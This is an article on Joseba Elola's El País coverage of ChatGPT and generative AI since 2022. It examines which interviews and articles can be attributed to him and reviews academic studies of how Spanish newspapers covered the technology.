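# Joseba Elola's coverage of ChatGPT and generative AI in El País since late 2022

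## Joseba Elola, the Ideas section and the arrival of ChatGPT

Joseba Elola is a journalist at the Spanish daily newspaper El País. Since 2018 he has edited Ideas, the paper's section on contemporary thought, trends and debates. He was in that post when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and brought generative AI to wide public attention. Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or code on request, using patterns learned from large collections of examples. Little of Elola's own writing since then is easy to find, and at least three substantial El País articles on AI from the period are by other writers.

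Elola's career at El País falls into three periods, according to Georgetown University's *Joseba Elola*, a biographical note dated 4 November 2025. From 2006 to 2015 he wrote interviews and long features for the Sunday edition. He covered the 15-M movement, the protests against austerity and the established parties that filled Spanish squares from 15 May 2011, and the first disclosures by WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. In 2010 WikiLeaks released some 250,000 US State Department cables, which reached Spanish readers through El País. According to Georgetown University, Elola was instrumental in getting them into the paper.

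From 2015 to 2018 he wrote interviews and features on culture, philosophy and "the impact of new technologies on our way of life" for Ideas and for El País Semanal, the newspaper's weekend magazine. He then took over Ideas. So he had been writing about how technology affects people's lives for some years before ChatGPT existed, and he came to the subject from general reporting and cultural journalism. The biography mentions no particular article on AI, but it shows that he still ran Ideas in early November 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

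### What ChatGPT is, and why it reached a section on ideas

ChatGPT is a chatbot that writes replies to questions or instructions typed in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which its developers first train to predict text and then adjust to answer requests. In the first stage, the model processes passages from an enormous collection of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the passage's real continuation, then slightly changes the model's billions of internal numbers so that the right continuation becomes more likely. Over a vast quantity of text, the model picks up grammar, facts, styles and some patterns of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

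In the second stage, people write sample answers and rank competing ones, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. When someone asks a question, the model produces one fragment of the reply, adds it to the conversation and predicts the next, until the reply is complete. El Cronista's *ChatGPT sobre la Argentina de los años 90* explained to readers in Argentina that GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of neural network trained on large amounts of text. The article was itself a sign of the change, because its author interviewed ChatGPT about the Argentine economy rather than about engineering.

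Prediction also explains why the early version often stated falsehoods confidently, its best-known fault. Training rewards plausible continuations, which can be false. *ChatGPT is just the beginning*, an El País feature by Llaneras, Rizzi and Álvarez from late January 2023, quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, admitting that ChatGPT was "confident and wrong a significant fraction of the time". Later results can confirm or overturn such claims about what AI systems can or cannot do. Altman was describing an early version that OpenAI still called a "research release", and the company has replaced the underlying model many times since. The date of any article from this period therefore matters a good deal when judging what it said about the technology.

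The technology had been developing for years. Llaneras and colleagues put private investment in AI at $10 billion in 2013 and $160 billion in 2021, and they noted that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already beaten a professional Go player and predicted the structure of almost every known protein. Science and business reporters could handle those stories. Llaneras and colleagues called ChatGPT the first AI system to touch ordinary lives, which is too strong, since they also mention the voice assistants Alexa and Siri. It is more accurate to say that anyone who could write a sentence could now direct a powerful system and get a fluent answer. They expected consequences for work, learning, relations between countries and the definition of art, which is more than any technology desk covers.

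The Institute for Futures Studies' *Qué futuro tiene el futuro?* summarises an El País report by Patricia Gosálvez in which the political scientist Ludvig Beckman argued that democracy obliges the authorities to justify their decisions. A person who has lost a permit or a subsidy has a right to know why. Even programmers cannot see how self-learning systems reach their results, so his objection to using them would apply however good their decisions were.

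The sociologist Moa Bursell told Gosálvez about a different problem. One company's recruitment was more discriminatory with AI than when managers ran the whole process without an algorithm. The software selected a balanced set of candidates, but managers introduced bias when they made the final choice from that set.

Bursell's finding raises a doubt about a remedy that the Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina proposed in an interview with El País (Pascual, 2024). Cortina held that algorithms supply results but do not make decisions, so a person must answer for the final one, and that no algorithm should replace a judge, a teacher or a doctor. The two positions are compatible, because Cortina was concerned with who bears responsibility and Bursell with how the choices turned out. Bursell's case comes from a single company, but if the finding holds elsewhere, having a person make the final decision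 does not guarantee a fair outcome. Cortina acknowledged part of this problem when she warned that people tend to prefer comfort and will be tempted to adopt a ready-made result.

By 2024 Cortina had written a book about AI, something she had never imagined doing. Elola's section is meant for arguments of this sort, so it is easy to credit him by mistake with any El País article that contains one.

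### Writing an article and editing a section

Elola can influence what El País readers learn about AI by writing articles himself or by running the section that publishes other people's articles, and the evidence for these two kinds of influence differs.

The evidence for what Elola wrote is his byline. On an interview, a byline shows that he asked the questions and shaped the conversation for publication, but the answers are still the guest's. The headline may be the guest's words too, since El País often uses quotations as interview headlines. An opinion about AI can be attributed to Elola himself only if he expresses it in his own voice, in an introduction, an essay or a question that takes a position.

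Editing leaves much less evidence. A section editor commissions, rejects and cuts articles and decides which get the most room, but readers see almost none of this. To identify Elola as the editor of a colleague's article, one needs to know that it ran in Ideas while he was in charge. The web addresses of El País articles normally include the section name, which helps show where an article ran.

In October 2020, before ChatGPT's release, Ideas published Juan Carlos Sanz's interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Elola had edited the section for about two years by then, so his section gave Harari space, but that doesn't show that Elola chose him. Sanz may have proposed the interview, or a more senior editor may have asked for it, and only someone involved could confirm how it came about.

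Three articles on AI by colleagues show why this care is necessary:

- "ChatGPT is just the beginning" is the work of Kiko Llaneras, Andrea Rizzi and José A. Álvarez. A repost on the website Basic Income Today misprints two of the names, as "Kiko Llanera" and "Sandrea Rizzi", though Real Instituto Elcano's *Kiko Llaneras* confirms the right spelling of the first and identifies him as a data journalist at the newspaper.
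- "Preguntas muy humanas sobre la inteligencia artificial" ("Very human questions about artificial intelligence") is Gosálvez's report from Stockholm, where she interviewed five researchers. The Institute for Futures Studies says that it ran in the weekend supplement without saying which one, and that is too vague to place it in Ideas.
- The Cortina interview of 11 October 2024 is by Manuel G. Pascual, and a Portuguese translation published four days later keeps his name. A philosopher discussing a new book about AI would suit Ideas very well, but Pascual asked the questions, and the translation credits El País without naming a section.

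None of the three credits Elola with any part in the work. They show what El País published about AI while he was one of its section editors, but they don't count as articles of his own.

### How much of his own work can be found

The only article found with Elola's byline from after November 2022 is an interview with the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, *El ser humano contemporáneo solo se refugia del futuro con actitudes frívolas* (Elola, 2024), which El País published on 14 July 2024. The headline, a quotation, means roughly that people today take refuge from the future only in frivolous attitudes. Sloterdijk's website lists the interview with its date and Elola's name. The interview may discuss AI, but nothing in the listing indicates that it does.

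That count is a minimum, and the true number is probably higher. It comes from fifteen searches, thirteen of the web and two of news, in Spanish, English and Portuguese. They paired Elola's name with only three possible interviewees (Sloterdijk, Harari and the technology critic Evgeny Morozov), so they could easily have missed interviews with anyone else. No page from the El País website came up directly, and the newspaper's author page for Elola, the natural place to start a count, would not open. The search also ended early.

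Elola used to write about technology and daily life, so it would be a little surprising if he had published nothing on AI in four years. But a section editor may write seldom, and the searches cannot show whether he wrote little or his articles were badly indexed. A reliable count would need the newspaper's own archive, sorted by byline for the articles he wrote and by section for those he edited. Academic work on the newspaper does not fill the gap, since Ortega Garrido's *La prensa española frente a la inteligencia artificial* studies the language of El País's news and opinion on ChatGPT rather than the work of one editor.

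## What his interviews and features say about generative AI

No article under Elola's byline is known to discuss generative AI. The headline of his interview with Sloterdijk could refer to AI, climate change or many other things, so it is not evidence of either man's views on the technology.

Three other El País pieces seemed like they might be his. Javier Salas wrote one of them, *From fascination to fear of a hidden agenda*, the November 2023 feature on ChatGPT's first year. The other two are interviews that circulate online without the interviewer's name, so either could be by Elola or a colleague.

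### Two interviews without a named interviewer

The earlier of the two, El País' *Melanie Mitchell*, dates from April 2024 and was prompted by her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. She said that she used generative AI all the time but that its failures were hard to predict, which made it risky to trust without a person checking. She said this was because people learn much of their common sense from experience and never write it down, so a system trained on text and images misses it. She suspected that the big leap would come when a machine actively explored the world as a child does, perhaps in a robot's body.

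The interviewer's best challenge was to ask whether the process matters if the system does its job. Mitchell conceded that it may not for narrow tasks, since her car's GPS finds routes very well without any concept of a road. But she described a self-driving car that braked hard because a billboard beside the road showed a stop sign. She thinks only a system that understands the world as people do can avoid such mistakes. The example shows that a system can fail when it misreads context, but it doesn't show that human-like understanding is the only solution, since more varied training might also have prevented the error.

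Mitchell herself gave a reason to be cautious about such predictions. She recalled that people once thought grandmaster chess, translation and conversation would each require human-level intelligence, but machines managed all three without it. Tasks that now seem to require a body could also turn out not to need one. Much of the progress between her interview and late 2026 came from models without bodies, which counts against her expectation about robots but does not settle whether those models understand the world as a child does.

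The interviewer asked whether AI might fade like the metaverse, the virtual world that technology companies had promoted a few years earlier. Mitchell expected a bubble and then disappointment, after which AI would prove useful but less brilliant than people had hoped. She pointed to the 1950s and 1960s, when researchers promised human-level machines within a few years and later lost funding. She saw no reason why such machines were impossible, but said "I don't think we're that close right now". She was judging the systems of early 2024, which far more capable ones have since replaced.

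The interviewer pressed her less on risk. Asked about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fear that the technology could become hard to control, Mitchell called the idea that AI might destroy humanity very unlikely and speculative. She thought this idea drew attention away from disinformation, deepfakes and biased algorithms, and she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. She did not explain why great intelligence would bring those values with it, and the interviewer moved on to present-day threats without asking her to.

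Jobs are the headline subject of the other interview, El País' *Pilar Manchon, director at Google AI*. Manchón, who directs research strategy at Google AI, argued that industrial revolutions transform jobs rather than destroy them, and that this one is moving much faster. That speed weakens her reassurance. Even if new work eventually replaces the old, people will have less time to retrain, and those who lose their jobs may not get the new ones.

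Manchón wanted developers to put security before speed and still stay competitive, but these aims conflict whenever a rival is ready to release a product sooner. She also said the scientists calling for red lines at the United Nations deserved attention.

In the introduction to the Manchón interview, the interviewer describes AI as "one of the most disruptive and transformative tools ever created by humanity". If Elola wrote the introduction, this would be his first known statement about AI in his own words.

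## Which experts and sceptics were given space

The philosopher Peter Sloterdijk is the only guest Elola is known to have interviewed in the ChatGPT years. He may also have interviewed an AI researcher and a company executive, but those two interviews circulate without an interviewer's name.

The philosopher Sloterdijk is the only person confirmed to have been given space, with no confirmed AI researchers, executives, economists or other writers. His position on AI can't be classified, because the known details of Elola's interview with him don't reveal what he thinks of it.

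The other two interviews would fill some of the gaps. Melanie Mitchell counts as an AI researcher who doubted how capable the systems were, and Pilar Manchón as an executive who expects large benefits. Both labels are rough, since Mitchell also used generative AI regularly and Manchón also wanted more caution.

Even on this generous count, none of the guests mainly fears losing control of AI or mainly criticises the power of technology companies, and none is an economist or novelist. But three guests can fill at most three of the twenty combinations of five professions and four positions, so there were certain to be gaps whatever Elola preferred. Readers can also encounter a view that no guest holds, as when Mitchell's interviewer raised the fear of losing control in a question.

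### Do the interviews follow book launches?

Publishers tend to offer authors for interviews in the weeks when their books come out, because the authors have set time aside and newspapers have a reason to run the interviews then. If Elola chose guests mainly in this way, publication dates would explain much of his guest list, and his own views on AI would explain less.

Sloterdijk's recent book on Prometheus does not explain the July 2024 interview. The German original came out in 2023, but Siruela didn't publish the Spanish translation, *Prometeo arrepentido*, until 2026, about two years after the interview. Its subtitle, roughly "from the gift of fire to the global blaze", doesn't suggest a book about AI either. Another of his many books may have been new in Spanish that summer, so the reason for the only confirmed case remains unclear. Elola's own interests may also explain it, since Georgetown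 University lists philosophy among the subjects of his earlier interviews.

The launch explanation fits the Mitchell interview, which was prompted by her book, better than Manchón's, which has no evident connection with a book. A third El País interview, with the philosopher Adela Cortina, also followed a new book, but Pascual conducted it, so it is evidence about the newspaper's habits rather than Elola's. By then Cortina had written more than thirty books and won Spain's National Essay Prize in 2014, so El País might well have wanted to talk to her about AI without a launch.

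A book launch explains the date of an interview better than the choice of guest, since an editor still has to pick one author from all those with new books. But launches do limit the choice, because professors and essayists write books far more often than translators or call-centre workers whose jobs AI has changed. A section that relied on launches would therefore include few interviews with those workers.

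It would also lag behind events. Spanish readers waited three years for Sloterdijk's book, and Mitchell's book came out in English in 2019, well before ChatGPT. A good interviewer can compensate by asking about current events, as Mitchell's did, but the interview still tends to centre on the book's subject.

### Early coverage in the wider Spanish press

Academic studies of the Spanish press offer larger samples than Elola's few known interviews. *Flujo de opinión en cinco diarios en los 100 primeros días* (González-Arias and López-García, 2023) examines the opinions that five newspapers carried just after ChatGPT's release. Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos (2024), who had a few more months of coverage available, compared eight newspapers in *Periodismo e inteligencia artificial*. Andrés Ortega Garrido, of the University of Bergamo, studied El País alone in a chapter for Almazán-López, Cabanés-Cacho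 and Bumbury's collection *IA, educación y medios de comunicación* (2024). *Inteligencia artificial en la prensa* (Quian and Sixto-García, 2024) is about newspapers' own use of AI.

| Study | Sample | Period | Method | El País |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| González-Arias and López-García | 176 texts from five newspapers | 30 November 2022 to early March 2023 | Coding of opinions by subject and speaker | Included |
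| Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos | 160 articles, 20 from each of eight newspapers | The latest 20 up to 1 June 2023 | Content analysis, plus chatbot scoring of tone | Included, with 20 articles |
| Ortega Garrido | 40 texts from one newspaper | November 2022 to November 2023 | Software analysis of keywords and recurring phrases | The only newspaper |
| Quian and Sixto-García | Nine newspapers approached, two replies | Survey in March and April 2023 | Questionnaire and a test for AI-written text | Approached, but no reply |

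All four studies cover a period before the 2024 Mitchell and Sloterdijk interviews, so they show only how newspapers first handled ChatGPT. Later coverage may be quite different.

Quian and Sixto-García tell us least about the choice of guests. The two newspapers that answered them, El Mundo and eldiario.es, said they did not yet use AI but planned to, and the test of their published texts found no sign of AI writing. A larger survey from the same year, *Uso periodístico de la IA en medios de comunicación españoles* (2023), drew on 88 replies from 100 media organisations and found that 60% used AI, mostly to distribute news, deal with audiences or gather information automatically. Two newspapers are too few to contradict that. In any case, a newsroom's use of AI does not determine whether its editors interview critics or enthusiasts.

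### Whose opinions the newspapers carried

González-Arias and López-García come closest to asking who got space. They looked for statements that took a side on a disputed question about ChatGPT. For each one, they recorded the question and whose opinion it was, either the article's author or someone the author quoted. That distinction matters for interviews, where the guest's opinions and the journalist's appear in the same text. They identified eight subjects and eleven groups of speakers.

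The prevailing opinion was that ChatGPT was an extraordinary technical milestone whose mistakes showed how immature it was. Critics mainly complained that it could not tell true from false, that nobody could see how it reached its answers, and that it did not account for its sources. Speakers also described a commercial war for control of AI and called for laws against malicious use. So within about three months, Spanish newspapers were reporting worries about misuse and corporate rivalry, two subjects that few of Elola's possible guests would have raised unprompted.

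The sample's limits matter more for a section like Ideas than for daily news. González-Arias and López-García collected only open-access texts containing the word "ChatGPT", so they would have missed an interview behind a paywall or a philosopher's discussion of thinking machines that didn't name the product. They also dropped three newspapers that had published too little on the subject, which tilts the results towards newspapers that took an early interest.

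Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos found that articles on AI relied most often on sources from business, education and science. They also summarised 2022 research by De Lara, which found that 62% of the sources the Spanish press quoted about AI were scientists, technicians or programmers, 25% were from business and economics, and 8.3% were politicians. That leaves under 5% for everyone else, presumably including philosophers. An interview with a philosopher such as Sloterdijk or Cortina would therefore give space to someone whose profession was seldom quoted in ordinary reporting on AI.

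The same review cited work by Sun and colleagues, which found that American and British newspapers rarely gave space to dissenters or ordinary citizens. A section on contemporary thought can give dissenters more space, but it is less suited to including ordinary citizens because its usual guests are people with a theory to discuss.

El País had the longest articles of the eight newspapers, at 1,052 words on average, while the digital newspaper Okdiario had the shortest, at 515. Long articles have room for several sources, and Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos found that staff journalists usually offered more points of view than news agencies did. El País published its twenty articles in little more than three weeks and used no agency copy in them.

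Men signed eleven of those twenty articles and women signed seven, while the other two carried only the newspaper's name. Only Okdiario had a larger share by women. These figures don't cover the gender of the people quoted, but they suggest that El País usually names its journalists on articles about AI. The original Mitchell and Manchón interviews therefore probably had bylines that are missing from the circulating copies. Finding the originals would quickly settle whether either interview is Elola's.

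### Was the coverage hostile?

Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos judged the newspapers' attitude to AI to be neutral. They based this on scores from ChatGPT and BingChat, Microsoft's chatbot, which rated each headline and its introductory lines from -1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Using chatbots to assess coverage of chatbots is a little awkward, but a more practical problem is that headlines can mislead. An alarming quotation at the top of an interview would lower the score even if the interviewer spent the whole conversation arguing against it.

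Ortega Garrido's results look more negative. His 40 texts, about 40,000 words in all, were 30 news items, six opinion articles, three interviews and one editorial. The software compared each word's frequency in these texts with its frequency in a collection of billions of words of Spanish from the web. Words unusually common in the El País texts became keywords, and among those that carried a judgement, he found more negative than positive ones.

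A high score in the ranking marks a subject as distinctive, but doesn't necessarily mean that El País wrote about it often. "Deepfakes", meaning convincing fake videos, images or recordings, scored highest in his published selection although it appeared only six times. "Algoritmo" appeared 31 times and scored less than half as much. The method gives higher scores to words that are rare in the comparison collection, which dates from 2018, when "deepfakes" was still a new word.

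Some of the words also measure attitude poorly. "Catastrofista" and "agorero" (doomsayer) sound negative, but a writer enthusiastic about AI may use them to dismiss its critics. "Vertebrador", which means something like "unifying", was one of the few positive words, but in Ortega Garrido's example it described design rather than AI. He did check words in context and noticed, for instance, that "compartir" (to share) turned negative when the subject was personal data. But several of these words occurred only two to five times, so a few articles could have changed the result.

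His claim that the collection holds practically everything El País published on ChatGPT in its first year is also doubtful. Gómez-Calderón and Ceballos found 20 El País articles on AI between 9 May and 1 June 2023, a rate of roughly 300 a year. If only a quarter of those dealt with ChatGPT, the total would still be nearly twice the 40 he collected. Three of the articles he quoted appeared on consecutive days in late November 2023, so his search may have favoured recent texts. The three interviews in his collection are therefore a poor guide to how many El País ran.

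Many of the highest-ranking keywords were the names of ChatGPT's designers, experts who had commented on it and politicians concerned with regulating it. These names would have been more useful for finding out who got space, but Ortega Garrido set them aside to concentrate on themes, a sensible choice for a linguist. Sorting the names by profession and position would give a baseline to compare with the guests in Ideas.

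Two articles he quoted divided the debate into two camps. A review of *Alter Ego*, a Spanish television series about thinking machines, contrasted utopians with catastrophists, and an opinion piece by a lawyer contrasted people who saw only opportunities with people who saw only dangers. Mitchell fits neither camp, so a newspaper that chose one person from each would have left her out.
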